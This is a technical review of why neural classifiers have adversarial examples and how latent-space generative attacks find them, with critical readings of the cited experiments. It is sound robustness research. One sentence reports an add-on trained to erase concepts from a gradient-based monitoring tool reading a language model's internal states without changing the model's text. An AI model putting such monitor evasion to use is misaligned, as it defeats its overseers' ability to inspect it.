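### Shrinking the leftover weights

If the problem comes from initial weights that training doesn't change, smaller initial weights should help. When their standard deviation is β instead of 1/√d, the normal part of the gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m), with the same high probability. Setting β to 1/(d√2) brings this bound below 1/√d, or 0.036 for MNIST, and changing a point's predicted class then takes a step about as long as the image vector.

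L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² to the loss, has a similar effect. Each training step multiplies the normal weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size, and nothing in the data pushes them back up. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, it takes about 37,000 steps to reach the same limit of 1/√d.

Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network with smaller initial weights on the projected MNIST digits and random points from a 28-dimensional sphere. Dividing the first layer's initial weights by a larger factor moved the decision boundary further away in directions normal to the data subspace, but hardly changed the distance within the subspace.

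Regularisation helps less clearly on ordinary MNIST digits. Li and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of weight decay, a common way to apply an L2 penalty, and attacked them with FGSM. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly as the attack grew stronger, so more decay did not reliably make the networks more robust. However, their digits had not been projected onto a flat subspace, and they trained for only ten epochs (passes through the training set).

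### Beyond flat data and two layers

The theorem covers networks in which only the first layer learns, but the main step also works for deeper ones. In any fully connected network, training on a point x changes each first-layer weight vector by a multiple of x. Since x has no normal part, the normal part of the weight vector stays fixed and has no effect on how the later layers train. Let a be the vector of derivatives of the trained network's output with respect to the inputs of its first-layer neurons. The normal part of the input gradient then has length about ‖a‖√(ℓ/d). For the two-layer network, ‖a‖² is k/m, which matches the earlier result. For a deeper network, ‖a‖ depends on training, so its value can't be known in advance.

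The argument does not hold for convolutional networks, which include most image classifiers. They apply the same small filter at every position, so a filter learned from patches of real images also determines the response to patterns that no whole image contains. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) studies convolutional networks with random weights, but its results may not hold for trained networks.

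The argument that training leaves the weights unchanged in directions perpendicular to the data also fails on curved manifolds. On a circle, the direction perpendicular to the curve at one point is tangent to it a quarter of the way round, so training does adjust the weights along that direction. Melamed and colleagues left curved manifolds as an open problem.

Part of this intuition holds on a curved surface, where the data still don't determine the normal part of a classifier's gradient. Adding a smooth function that is zero everywhere on the surface leaves every prediction there unchanged, but it can give the normal part of the gradient almost any value. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, used this freedom on the internal states of language models. They trained a small add-on that erased concepts from the output of a gradient-based monitoring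 tool without changing the text that the model produced. They note that regularisation and the network's capacity both influence which of the many possible gradients training produces.

### Tilting along faint directions

Real images also vary at least slightly in most directions. Melamed and colleagues report that the 216 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most account for 95% of the variance, and the remaining 2,856 account for the other 5%. Training does update the weights along those low-variance directions.

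In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many tiny changes add up to a large one. They argued that the total change grows with the number of inputs, but so does the classifier's weighted sum, which the change has to overturn. When they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51, the perturbations needed to fool a linear classifier looked no fainter than before. This is a weak test, because enlarging an image adds pixels but little new information. They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so following its gradient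 turns a black right half white, which changes the image's true class.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its weight vector points from one class average to the other. They measured the vulnerability of any other linear classifier by its deviation angle, the angle between its weight vector and the nearest-centroid classifier's. At 0°, the shortest way across the boundary is straight towards the other class. Near 90°, the boundary runs almost parallel to the line between the two averages and passes very close to both.

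A classifier can tilt a long way without losing accuracy if it tilts along a direction z in which the data barely vary. For Gaussian data with variance v_z along z and v along the direction that originally separated the classes, tilting the weight vector from angle θ₁ to θ₂ towards z changes the label of this share of the data:

(1/π) · [arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₁)]

With v = 1 and v_z = 10⁻⁶, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels. But it shortens the distance from a class average to the boundary by a factor of cos 9°/cos 81°, which is more than six.

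Tanay and Griffin attribute this tilt to overfitting. If a few training images are on the wrong side of the boundary, tilting it along a faint direction can move those particular images to the correct side. This requires large weights, which weak regularisation permits. With very strong regularisation, their classifier converged to the nearest-centroid classifier. L2 regularisation therefore helps on this account as well as in Melamed and colleagues' theorem, but here it limits weights that training uses to fit the images, whereas in the theorem it shrinks weights that training never changed.

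*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) gives a different reason, incomplete training. Wing size separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have larger wings than a hummingbird, so a good classifier also needs a fainter cue such as the beak. Gradient descent learns slowly along faint directions, so stopping early leaves the boundary close to the data. If so, longer training should improve robustness, whereas under the overfitting explanation it could reduce robustness.

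### The dimpled manifold

Tanay and Griffin's mathematics covers only linear classifiers. For neural networks, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed an explanation of how the boundary comes to lie so near the data in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. Their example is a flat sheet halfway up a cube, covered with clusters of red and blue points in a chessboard pattern. When they trained a network on this data, it produced a boundary that lay almost flat along the sheet, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones. Vertical walls between the clusters would also have separated the colours, while keeping the boundary well away from most points. With the boundary the network learned, the shortest way across from a red point is a tiny step straight down.

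Shamir and colleagues divide training into two phases. In the clinging phase, which is usually fast, the updates pull the decision boundary towards the sheet from whichever side it started on. In the slower dimpling phase, they push shallow dents into the boundary so that each cluster ends up on the correct side. If the network's output changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet, shallow dents are enough for confident predictions, and the boundary can bend gently. But this steepness also means that every image has an adversarial example close to it. Adversarial training has to make the dents deeper, which takes longer and forces sharper turns between neighbouring clusters. Shamir and colleagues think this is why robust networks tend to be less accurate.

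The evidence for the two phases in real networks is weak. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from the test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. But the distance was already small at the start, since even a random boundary in so many dimensions passes close to most points.

Melamed worked on both papers, and the later one presents its theorem as a continuation of the dimpled model, but the mechanisms differ. Clinging requires training to change the normal weights, which never change in the theorem. Training can change them in the chessboard example because the sheet is at height 0.5, not 0, so every training point has a vertical component.

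### Projecting PGD onto the manifold and off it

To test the model on photographs, Shamir and colleagues needed the tangent directions at each image. They trained an autoencoder. For each image, they then slightly changed each number in its code, one at a time, and recorded how the decoded image changed. These changes span a flat approximation of the manifold around the image.

They then compared three versions of PGD with an L2 limit. The ordinary version follows the gradient. The on-manifold version projects the gradient onto the flat approximation before each step, and the off-manifold version keeps only the part perpendicular to that approximation. All three versions then rescale each step to a set length and stop as soon as the label changes.

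| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimensions | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the approximate manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Mean distance, on-manifold PGD | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
| On-manifold distance ÷ ordinary distance | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
| Off-manifold distance ÷ ordinary distance | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Length of an ordinary perturbation ÷ length of its on-manifold part | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
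| The same ratio for a random vector | 7 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

Forbidding steps along the manifold barely increases the distance to an adversarial example, but allowing only those steps makes it roughly four to six times longer. The on-manifold attack adds a loop to the top of a 7 to make it a 9 and shortens an aeroplane's wings to make it a bird, while the off-manifold attack adds faint noise around the object.

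These distances are weaker evidence than they look, because they mostly reflect how much of the gradient lies in the tangent plane. If the scores change linearly near an image, keeping only the on-manifold part of the gradient lengthens the attack by the factor in the second-last row. The predicted factors are 3.68, 5.59 and 5.5, close to the measured 3.64, 6.23 and 5.70. A random vector would also lie mostly off the manifold, because there are many more normal directions than tangent ones. The perturbations are nearer to the manifold than a random vector would be on MNIST and ImageNet, and farther from it only on CIFAR-10. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is different because a linear classifier can solve it.

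The approximation is also rough. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder was trained only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction, about 26 times the distance to an ordinary adversarial example. The tangent plane they use for an image is therefore taken at a point much farther from the image than the attack moves it.

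Salvatore and colleagues argue that explanations of this kind are incomplete, because Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold as well. Shamir and colleagues' figures support this objection, since their on-manifold attack also succeeds, though only at a greater distance. However, on-manifold examples may be ordinary generalisation errors that need no special explanation, a view that Stutz and colleagues' work supports.

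### Perturbations that carry information

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations contain much more than noise. If the normal part of the gradient is left over from random initial weights, a perturbation that follows it should contain only noise.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

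E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation δ of every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will learn to use a faint texture as readily as a pair of ears if both predict the label equally well.

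To see whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image, often at random, altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. A new network trained only on these images still classified unaltered test images with good accuracy. The only useful link between the training images and their labels was in the perturbations, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also predict the class of real images.

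They also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. *Distill*, an online journal, published responses from several research groups. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the sceptics among them replicated and extended the findings.

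Melamed and colleagues' mechanism can't produce this result. A pattern perpendicular to all real data is absent from every test image, so a network that has learned the pattern can't use it to classify those images. Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation instead. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cat images and ε above the guacamole images. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε and each guacamole up by 2ε, and swaps their labels. If the second network's boundary follows this warped surface and dents by ε around each point, it ends up where the first network's boundary was, so the second network labels ordinary cats correctly.

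This works only if the second boundary stays that close to the altered images. All the images now labelled "guacamole" are at height −2ε, and all those labelled "cat" are at +2ε. A flat boundary at height 0 would separate them with twice the margin, but it would run through the original images and so would not separate the original cats from the original guacamole. Shamir and colleagues give a diagram of a boundary that stays close to the altered images, but no measurement showing that this occurs.

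They also suggest that the two accounts describe the same thing, with off-manifold directions corresponding to non-robust features. This can't be true for a flat manifold, because a feature that never varies across real images can't predict their labels. The suggestion could be true if "off-manifold" directions include those in which real images vary only a little. An autoencoder with 128 dimensions leaves out plenty of small variations in CIFAR-10, and Shamir and colleagues would count all of them as off-manifold in their experiment.

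Transfer between networks also suggests that adversarial perturbations depend on the data. Two networks with independent initial weights have independent leftover weights, so an attack built from one network's leftover weights should affect the other no more than random noise does. Boundary tilting can explain some transfer if networks trained on the same images tilt along the same faint directions. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main problem their model leaves open, and hope that the shared shape of the image manifold will help to explain it. Ilyas and colleagues argue that transfer is expected because different networks trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' experiment with split training data, in which sharing training digits helped transfer more than sharing layer sizes.

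Non-robust features don't account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network learns nothing useful. Gorton and Lewis (2025) see no consensus on the mechanism. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, they propose one that doesn't depend on a manifold. Networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap, and an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features until their overlaps add up to a false signal. In their toy networks, which represent 100 features with 20 hidden units, more overlap generally made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced the overlap.

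### Why robust networks have different gradients

The input gradients of a standard network look like noise. In an adversarially trained network, they often trace the outline of the object, and moving an image far enough along them produces a recognisable image of another class. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains this by separating the gradient into parts tangent and normal to the data manifold.

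For very small random noise, the average squared change in a network's output is proportional to the squared length of its gradient. If the noise is restricted to directions normal to the manifold, only the normal component of the gradient contributes. A network is therefore insensitive to off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient is nearly tangent to the manifold. This is little more than a restatement, and it does not explain why robust training, which penalises sensitivity equally in every direction, should reduce sensitivity in the normal directions first.

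Their answer is that the two parts of the penalty face different resistance. Training minimises the classification loss plus a penalty, which for one common method is

λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖tangent part‖² + λ‖normal part‖²

Cats and dogs both lie on the manifold, so a classifier's output has to change somewhere along it. Reducing the tangent part of the gradient too far therefore causes errors, while reducing the normal part causes none on real images. This resembles the L2 penalty in Melamed and colleagues' theorem, which shrinks the normal weights because fitting the data doesn't require them. Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous proof for deep networks.

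Srinivas and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 fit the argument. They estimated the tangent directions with an autoencoder and added random noise of a fixed size either along the manifold or perpendicular to it. With little or no robust training, their ResNet-18 networks reacted more to the perpendicular noise. As robust training got stronger, the reaction to perpendicular noise fell steadily, while the reaction to noise along the manifold hardly changed. Deeper dimples would produce the same pattern, since the boundary would move away in the normal directions and stay where it was along the surface. The networks' gradients looked most like those of an image-generating diffusion model at these moderate strengths of robust training. With still stronger training, the networks also became less sensitive along the manifold, and their accuracy dropped steeply.

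## Searching the latent space of a generative model

Shamir and colleagues kept PGD near the data manifold by projecting each gradient onto a flat approximation of the manifold, which is accurate only close to the starting image. Latent-space attacks don't need this approximation because they change the code z instead of the image. However far z moves, g(z) is still an image that the generator g can produce.

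Take an image x that a classifier f labels correctly as y, and let z be its code. Many of these attacks look for the smallest change ζ to the code that causes an error:

minimise ‖ζ‖, subject to f(g(z + ζ)) ≠ y

Others set a limit η on ‖ζ‖ and look for the highest loss within it. Either way, the attack runs through the same steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
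| Train a generator | Real images | g | g can't produce some real images, or produces unrealistic ones |
| Invert | The image x | A code z with g(z) close to x | g(z) differs visibly from x |
| Change the code | z | z + ζ | The new code is of a kind that rarely or never came up in training |
| Decode | z + ζ | The image g(z + ζ) | The image has artefacts, or its true class has changed |
| Query the classifier | The decoded image | A label, probabilities or a gradient | A label alone gives little guidance on where to move next |
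| Stop | The results so far | The first error, or the nearest one found | The true nearest error may be much closer |

### Finding the code of an image

Photographs don't come with codes, so the attacker has to find a z for which g(z) is as close to x as possible. Researchers call this inversion. An autoencoder includes an encoder that does it in one pass, but a GAN doesn't. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, therefore trained a separate network, the inverter h, to go with their GAN:

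minimise E‖g(h(x)) − x‖ + λ · E[d(z, h(g(z)))]

The first term penalises any difference between a real image and its reconstruction after encoding and decoding. The second penalises the distance d between a random code and the code recovered by decoding and re-encoding it. This keeps the inverter's codes close to the Gaussian distribution from which the GAN drew its codes in training.

For MNIST, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, adjusted the code directly by gradient descent, with four restarts, instead of using an inverter. This is slower because every image needs its own optimisation, but it reduces the error for that image. Zhao and colleagues combined the two methods and found that adjusting the inverter's code by gradient descent improved their adversarial examples.

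If the generator can't produce x exactly, every code leaves some reconstruction error. The attack then starts from g(z) instead of x, and the classifier may already mislabel g(z). In that case the search succeeds without changing the code at all, and the generator is to blame. (Defense-GAN, a defence that replaces each input with its reconstruction, fell to a search over pairs of codes.)

Buzhinsky and colleagues checked for the effect of reconstruction error by measuring accuracy on reconstructed images. Their five gender classifiers scored 94.7% to 97.5% on real photographs of faces and 94.4% to 98.4% on reconstructions. Four of the five did slightly better on the reconstructions, perhaps because each class had its own autoencoder, which may have made the faces more typical of their class. On bedrooms and churches, accuracy fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. Reconstruction error therefore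 explains very little of their attacks' success.

A larger latent code reduces reconstruction error. StyleGAN2, a GAN best known for generating faces, normally feeds one vector of 512 numbers to all of its layers. *Geometry Preserving Loss Functions Promote Improved Adaptation of Blackbox Generative Model* (2026) instead inverts images into a space of 18 vectors, or 9,216 numbers, because the reconstructions are better. But this larger space includes combinations of vectors that never occurred in training, so the resulting images are less likely to be realistic.

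A normalizing flow has no reconstruction error because it is invertible. Every input has exactly one code, and decoding that code returns the input. The drawback is that random noise and ordinary PGD examples also have codes, so only the limit on ‖ζ‖ keeps the search near realistic images.

### Sampling outwards from the code

Zhao and colleagues designed their attack for classifiers that return only a label, including random forests, which have no gradients. It works as follows:

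1. Compute the code z = h(x) and set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw N random codes at distances between r and r + Δr from z.
3. Decode them all and query the classifier.
4. If no label has changed, increase r by Δr and return to step 2.
5. Otherwise, return the misclassified image whose code is closest to z.

The image experiments used Δr = 0.01 and N = 5,000. A label counts as changed if it differs from the classifier's own prediction for x, so the attack needs no labelled data.

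The distance the search finds is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error. In 64 dimensions, a random step usually runs almost parallel to a flat decision boundary. Even the best of many thousands of random steps has only about half of its length pointing straight at the boundary, so the search would stop at about twice the distance of the nearest error. A second version of the search, which starts with a wide range and repeatedly halves it, gave similar results about four times as fast.

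The first experiments used MNIST digits and a GAN with codes of 64 numbers. Dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet, a small convolutional network, label it a 3. On 64 by 64 photographs of churches and towers, the attack sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and turned a tree into a tower. In a picture of the Eiffel Tower, narrowing the tower and turning a woman into a building made the classifier label the picture a church. This two-class classifier was right on only 71.3% of test images, so errors were easy to find.

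Input-gradient attacks are harder to apply to text because any change to a word is noticeable. Zhao and colleagues used an autoencoder that represents sentences as continuous codes, and attacked classifiers that label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example, the first sentence describes a man grilling and the second is "The man is walking his dog", which contradicts it. Changing the second to "The man is walking by the dog" made the simplest classifier label it as following from the first. For the most accurate classifier, the search returned "A man is winning a race", which has little to do with the original.

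They also tested Google Translate's English-to-German translation in October 2017. A translation has no class label, so they counted it as an error when an English sentence with two verbs had a translation with only one. The search found "People sitting in a living room eating", whose translation omitted "eating".

| Task | Classifier | Test accuracy | Average distance in latent space | Judged natural |
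|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Random forest, 5 trees | 90.45% | 1.24 | 88% |
| Digits | LeNet | 98.71% | 1.61 | 71% |
| Sentences | Averaged word vectors | 62.04% | 0.12 | – |
| Sentences | LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 86% |
| Sentences | TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 78% |

The last column gives the share of answers that a digit looked handwritten or that a sentence was grammatical. These answers come from two small pilot studies, one with 20 digits and 13 responses per question, and the other with 20 sentence pairs and 4 responses per question. In a separate comparison on LeNet, people found the changes more natural than FGSM's 78% of the time.

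Fooling more accurate classifiers required moving a larger distance in the latent space. Zhao and colleagues found the same correlation across 80 MNIST classifiers and suggest using this distance to compare classifiers when no labelled test data exist. Buzhinsky and colleagues also found the correlation for faces and scenes, using a gradient-based search. However, robustness to pixel changes was not correlated with larger latent distances.

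### Drift of the true label

The pilot studies tested whether the altered inputs looked natural and how close they were to the originals, but not whether they still belonged to the same class. A church that has been sharpened and narrowed enough may have become a tower. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes small changes to the code preserve the class, and that this assumption sometimes failed.

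Without a limit on the radius, the search is almost certain to succeed, because as it widens, the generator will eventually produce an image of a real tower, for which the label "tower" is correct. A success rate is therefore not very informative unless it is reported with a distance limit or a check of the labels.

The drift should be worst for good classifiers, since the search has to go further to find an error. The human judgements fit this, as people rated 81% of the altered sentences for the LSTM as similar to the original, but only 58% of those for the more accurate TreeLSTM. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) describes a similar result from an earlier study by Riccio and Tonella, in which inputs that caused errors were more likely to be invalid if the system under test was good.

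Much of the evidence on drift comes from software testing, where researchers use the same kind of search to find inputs on which a model fails. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) compares autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models, and relies on people to judge both the realism and the class of the images. Automatic checks can detect whether an image resembles the training data, but an image of a church that has changed into a realistic tower still passes.

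One remedy is to keep codes close to the centre of the latent distribution, where the generator was trained most. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) reports that assessors accepted 11 of 25 altered MNIST digits (44%) as valid without this restriction, and 80% with a moderate restriction. Stutz and colleagues also limit drift by using a separate generator for each class.

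### Following the gradient through the generator

An attacker who knows the classifier's parameters doesn't have to sample at random and can follow the gradient with respect to the code, as Stutz and colleagues did. Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, write the resulting update as

ζ ← Π( ζ + α · ∇L / ‖∇L‖ )

where L is the loss on g(z + ζ), the gradient is with respect to ζ, and Π shortens ζ if it is longer than η. This is PGD with the code in place of the pixels.

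On CIFAR-10, using the normalizing flow Glow, three steps of size 0.5 with a limit of η = 1 lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-18 from about 95% to 58.8%. The accuracy of a network trained on PGD examples fell further, from about 85% to 36.2%. Random changes to the latent code, though about ten times as long, lowered the standard network's accuracy only to 90.5%.

Despite this difference in length, the gradient search and the random changes altered the pixels by similar amounts, with average L2 distances of 4.61 and 4.18, so distance in the latent space is a poor guide to how much the image changes. PGD with a limit of 0.03 per pixel value moved the images by only 1.13. Yet the latent-space examples were much closer to the training images by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two collections of images using the features of a standard network (3.65, against 23.61 for PGD).

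Buzhinsky and colleagues looked for the smallest successful change instead. Their search lowers the margin

(score of the correct class) − (highest score of any other class)

until it becomes negative, and then restarts from other points within a smaller limit. For faces and scenes, the changes it found were often hard to see, and smaller than those that Zhao and colleagues had shown.

Buzhinsky and colleagues also tried to keep the search out of improbable regions. In k dimensions, a random Gaussian code has a length close to √k. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of ε makes it longer by a factor of about √(1 + ε²), so it is no longer typical. They therefore divided the original code by √(1 + ε²) before searching around it. With ε = 1, this shortens the code by 29% and makes the image look more like an average member of its class.

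This was only partly successful. On MNIST, the search still ended at unusually long codes, outside the region where the generator had learned to work. On faces with ε = 0.5, about half of the near-minimal changes produced visible artefacts, even though the altered codes were more probable than the originals. The images were better with ε = 1. A probable code makes a realistic image more likely, but a search for unusual images can find the generator's mistakes as well as the classifier's.

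Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *Black-box Adversarial Example Generation with Normalizing Flows*, search a flow's latent space using the classifier's probabilities instead of gradients. They draw a batch of codes from a Gaussian near z, keep those whose images come closest to being misclassified, move the centre of the Gaussian to their average, and repeat. After each round, they project the images into an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 around the original.

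Their attack succeeded on 99.1% of images for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, compared with 100% for PGD with 100 steps and full access. On three adversarially trained networks, its success rate was 40% to 41%, compared with 46% to 48% for PGD. The projection changes pixels directly after the flow has produced them, and nothing in that step keeps the image on a manifold, although Dolatabadi and colleagues say that their perturbations lie on the image manifold. In their figures, the perturbations follow the outlines of objects more closely than those of a competing black-box attack.

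Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019), in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, train a second encoder instead of searching separately for each image. This encoder learns to produce altered codes that stay close to the originals but cause errors when decoded. They also object to forcing codes into a Gaussian distribution, as many autoencoders do, because the codes can then lose information about the image.

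### Generating from scratch and editing attributes

An attacker who doesn't need to alter a particular photograph can skip inversion. Song, Shu and colleagues did this in 2018 with a class-conditional GAN, which takes a class c as well as a code. The attacker chooses c, draws a random code and searches the latent space until the classifier assigns the generated image to another class. Such images are often called unrestricted adversarial examples, because there is no original to measure their distance from.

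Starting the search from a generated image removes reconstruction error, but the true label then depends on the generator. If the GAN produces an ambiguous face or digit, the classifier's "error" may be a reasonable answer. Buzhinsky and colleagues compared searches from generated faces with searches from reconstructed photographs. The generated faces needed changes about 30% smaller on average to become adversarial, which Buzhinsky and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of the generated images.

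*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee et al., 2019) instead edits an existing photograph, changing only named attributes. It uses Fader Networks, a type of autoencoder for editing faces. During training, a discriminator learns to predict an attribute, such as glasses, from the encoder's code, and the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. The code then carries little information about glasses, so the decoder has to get that information from a separate number, *a*. The attack adjusts only *a*, by backpropagating the classifier's loss through the decoder.

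The target was a gender classifier with 99.7% accuracy. The table gives its accuracy on 500 altered photographs and compares the optimised attack with choosing the worst of ten random settings.

| Attributes the attack could change | Optimised | Worst of 10 random |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Three attributes in one Fader Network | 1.0–3.0% | 81.0–89.0% |
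| Three Fader Networks in sequence | 18.0–20.0% | 55.6–93.0% |
| Five attributes, AttGAN | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| Six attributes, AttGAN | 39.4% | 40.4% |

AttGAN is another face editor. With five attributes, ten random guesses did far better than the optimisation, so the 70.4% reflects the search getting stuck, not the classifier's ability to withstand the edits. Joshi and colleagues count every changed prediction as an error, even though AttGAN's attributes include a moustache, which people use as a cue to gender.

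They report that attribute attacks beat PGD, reducing accuracy to 1.0% while PGD reduced it to 26.2%. This comparison isn't informative. They gave PGD an L∞ radius of 1.74 to match the largest pixel change made by their own attack, so their pixel scale must be wider than 0 to 1. If it runs from −1 to 1, as is common for such models, this radius lets every pixel move across most of its range. A well-tuned attack with this radius should succeed every time, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, another input-gradient method, did reduce accuracy to zero.

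The classifier still correctly labelled some edited faces that had severe artefacts, so making an image unrealistic doesn't by itself cause an error.

### The limit of a k-dimensional code

A latent code of k numbers confines the search to a surface of at most k dimensions, and the nearest misclassified input usually lies off that surface. If the loss gradient pointed in a random direction in the n-dimensional input space, an attack confined to the surface would have to move about √(n/k) times as far as an unrestricted one.

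Joshi and colleagues studied the effect of k in a simplified setting. They built artificial data from ten MNIST digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, and let the attacker add perturbations only within a k-dimensional subspace. The classifier's accuracy fell as k increased. For a linear classifier with unit weight vector w, and two Gaussian classes with means ±θ and standard deviation σ, they also proved a bound:

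error rate under attack ≤ exp( −(w · θ − kcε)² / 2σ² )

Here ε is the L∞ limit and c depends on how the subspace lies relative to w. The bound applies while w · θ, the distance from a class mean to the boundary, is at least kcε. Each further dimension can use up another cε of that distance. Because this is an upper bound, it limits the damage an attack in few dimensions can do, but it doesn't show that an attack in many dimensions will succeed.

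Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a way around both the limited surface and the reconstruction error. Let z₀ be the code of the original image. Instead of submitting g(z) to the classifier, they submit

x′ = x + g(z) − g(z₀)

with pixel values clipped to the valid range. The difference g(z) − g(z₀) is a chord, a straight line between two points on the generator's surface. When z equals z₀ the two generated images cancel, and x′ is exactly x. The formula can also be read as g(z) + (x − g(z₀)), the new generated image plus all the detail that the generator missed in the original. When Khine and colleagues left this detail out, their images came out blurred, with distorted colours.

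They also prove that the set of all chords has at most 2k dimensions. Each chord depends on two codes, which together have 2k numbers. If the generator is Lipschitz, meaning it never stretches distances by more than some fixed factor, then the map from pairs of codes to chords is also Lipschitz, so it can't increase the dimension.

The theorem is correct, but it covers chords between any two codes. The published algorithm doesn't search that larger set, because it always fixes one end of the chord at z₀. Only z varies, so the search for any one image covers a shifted copy of the generator's surface, which still has at most k dimensions. Khine and colleagues credit the extra dimensions with speeding up the search, but the speedup more likely comes from cancelling the reconstruction error, which lets the attack approach the original image as closely as the decision boundary allows.

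Their search needs only the classifier's labels. It moves from z₀ in a random direction until the label changes, then uses binary search to find a point z_b on the decision boundary. Next it adds many small random vectors to z_b and records which ones cause an error. It estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary by averaging these vectors, after reversing the sign of those that don't cause an error. The search then follows a semicircle in that direction, with the line from z₀ to z_b as its diameter. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to z₀ than z_b is, so finding a new boundary point there reduces the change to the code.

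After 10,000 queries on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the chord method's adversarial images had an average L2 distance of 2.38 from the originals, compared with 4.66 for the best pixel-based attack tested. On a vision transformer, a pixel-based attack did better, with a distance of 1.71 against 3.10 for the chord method. The chord method had a clearer advantage when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, with distances of 12.8 against 21.6 on the ResNet-50 and 6.3 against 10.7 on the transformer.

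Khine and colleagues also compared the chord method with Latent-HSJA, which searches StyleGAN2's latent space without the correction. They measured perceptual difference with LPIPS, on which a lower score means the images look more alike. On a gender classifier, Latent-HSJA was ahead after 1,000 queries (0.052 against 0.111), but after 10,000 it had improved only to 0.037, while the chord method had reached 0.010. One would expect this if reconstruction error limits how close Latent-HSJA can get to the original image.

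These changes seem too small to be semantic, although Khine and colleagues describe them that way. Spread over 150,528 pixel values, an L2 distance of 2.38 is a root-mean-square change of 0.006, or about 1.6 brightness steps out of 255. That is as faint as the perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found for AlexNet in 2013. The added detail also means that the image x′ generally lies off the generator's surface. The generator is an ordinary autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct images but not to make every code decode to a realistic one. The results look natural mainly because they are almost identical to the original photographs.

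### Queries and computation

A step of PGD takes one forward and one backward pass through the classifier. A gradient step in the latent space also needs a forward and a backward pass through the generator, which may be the larger network. The latent-space attack further requires training the generator and inverting each image. Attacks without gradients need many more queries.

| Attack | What it needs from the classifier | Work per input |
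|---|---|---|
| PGD, as Yüksel and colleagues ran it | Gradients | 10 steps |
| Yüksel and colleagues, latent space | Gradients | 3 steps, each also through the flow |
| Dolatabadi and colleagues | Probabilities | 822–992 queries on average (median 180–460) |
| Khine and colleagues | Labels | 1,000–10,000 queries |
| Zhao and colleagues, sentences | Labels | About 1,200–2,600 queries |
| Zhao and colleagues, digits | Labels | About 800,000 queries |

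The query counts for Zhao and colleagues follow from their settings. An average distance of 1.61 for LeNet takes 161 rounds of 5,000 queries, or 805,000 in total, which the faster version would cut to roughly 200,000. For sentences, they drew only 100 codes per round.

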